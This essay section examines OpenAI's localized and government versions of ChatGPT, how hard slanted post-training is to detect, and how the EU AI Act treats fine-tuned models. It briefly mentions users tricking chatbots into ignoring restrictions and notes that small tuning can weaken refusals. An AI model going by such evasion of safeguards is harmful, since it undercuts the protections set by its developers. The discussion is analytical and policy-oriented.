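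A developer could check a government's description of its people against a survey, as in the earlier examples about alcohol. If the ministry asked for a version that condemned drinking and the survey showed that only half the residents condemned it, the developer would at least know that it was serving the state's view. OpenAI's localization policy doesn't include such a check. Surveys are also less reliable where people are afraid to criticise the authorities.

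OpenAI presented its country programme in 2025 as a way to spread "democratic AI" and as an alternative to authoritarian systems. Its stated principles included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. A chatbot that promoted a monarchy's politics would be hard to reconcile with this. OpenAI can reply that its red lines also apply to government customers, and that a country without access to its models might choose a system with no such limits.

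The red lines are broad, however. A government could plausibly say that a one-sided answer about its own record reflects the national outlook, and a critic could call the same answer manipulation. OpenAI both writes the rule and decides how to apply it. It also has a commercial interest in the result. Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

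The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* warns that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects, because generated text reaches every part of society. Albergotti is less worried about state control. He expects AI models to be harder for governments to control than social media, because users can trick a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions or run an open model on a phone. But people do that only if they suspect something is missing, so a slanted default mostly affects those who don't.

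### Whether users can see the local version

OpenAI's notices should work well for outright omissions. In Albergotti's example, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might see a message that the request violates local law. The user then knows that an answer exists and can look for it elsewhere.

Changes made through post-training are much harder to mark. Suppose tuning raises the share of replies that criticise drinking from 20% to 60%. No single reply has a passage missing, so there is nothing to label. Detecting the change requires asking the global and local versions the same question many times. With 100 replies from each, a rise from 20% to 60% would be unmistakable, but a rise from 20% to 25% could easily be chance. Outside researchers would need access to both versions to make this comparison, and they could not use a system reserved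 for government staff.

Reactions to earlier changes in ChatGPT give some idea of what users notice. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and it removed the older models from most users' menus. Many people complained that the answers had become worse or colder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the router had been broken for part of the launch day and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. OpenAI also restored paying users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. In September it began moving some emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model, and users who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o objected. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

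These complaints are weak evidence about hidden routing in general. They came from people who chose to post, and they combined anger at a technical fault, the loss of a familiar model and the switching itself. Still, they suggest that some users quickly notice a change of style and want to control it. Users can't be relied on to catch violations of OpenAI's localization rule, because it allows changes of tone, which they are likely to notice, but forbids changes to the balance of facts, which they could easily miss.

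### Whether users can leave it

Albergotti reports that OpenAI will keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, but without content that Emirati law prohibits. Rod Solaimani, OpenAI's regional policy lead, says nearly 80% of residents aged 18 to 34 use ChatGPT weekly (Gulf News, *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says*, 2026). How OpenAI applies local law in the global version could therefore affect many more people than the government version does.

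An Estonian student can use the ordinary ChatGPT at home. A civil servant whose employer provides only the government version has less choice at work, and someone applying for a permit can't choose which model the official consults. OpenAI says that people who use an organisation's account can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. That helps only if they know which version they have been using and the consumer product can lawfully answer the question.

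### European rules for modified models

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. An organisation that tunes someone else's model can also become a provider, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when.

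The main test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. As an indicative threshold, the Commission treats an organisation that tunes a model as a provider if the tuning took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the organisation can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

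Small adapters fall far below even the lower limit. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so tuning a model with 8 billion weights would reach the limit after

10²³ / (3 × 6 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.9 × 10¹¹ tokens

or about 700 billion. A community that supplied 38,000 comparisons of 1,000 tokens each would train its adapter on 38 million tokens, about 1/18,000 as many. Even 100 such adapters merged into one model would use only about 0.5% of the limit. The computing test therefore makes no practical difference to the choice between separate modules and a merged model.

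An organisation that crossed the limit would have to document only its own changes, including the new training data. But for a model with systemic risk, it would take on the full set of duties and have to notify the Commission.

The threshold doesn't apply to a company that tunes its own model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that tuning by the company or on its behalf always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. So OpenAI would remain the provider of the Estonian version no matter how much training it did. If a ministry tuned a model through OpenAI's servers, the Commission would decide case by case who had modified it, and control of the weights could be an important factor.

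Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update a model's documentation when an outsider's tuning is too minor to create a new model, although such tuning can change the model's biases. The law firm interprets this as leaving the duty with the original provider, which may not know about the change. The developer of a base model with 100 independently trained modules could then be responsible for documenting all of them.

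Organisations that only lightly tune a model still have obligations under the EU AI Act. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that sells a slightly tuned model under its own brand is the provider of an AI system, and providers have separate obligations. Chatbots must also make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). This disclosure doesn't tell users whose version they have or what its developer changed.

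The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of how much tuning changes behaviour, since even a little tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Because the threshold is only indicative, the European Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. However, its *General FAQ* describes crossing the threshold as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider, and adds that most fine-tuning will not qualify. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A shift in a chatbot's political outlook would count under the main test only if it also changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
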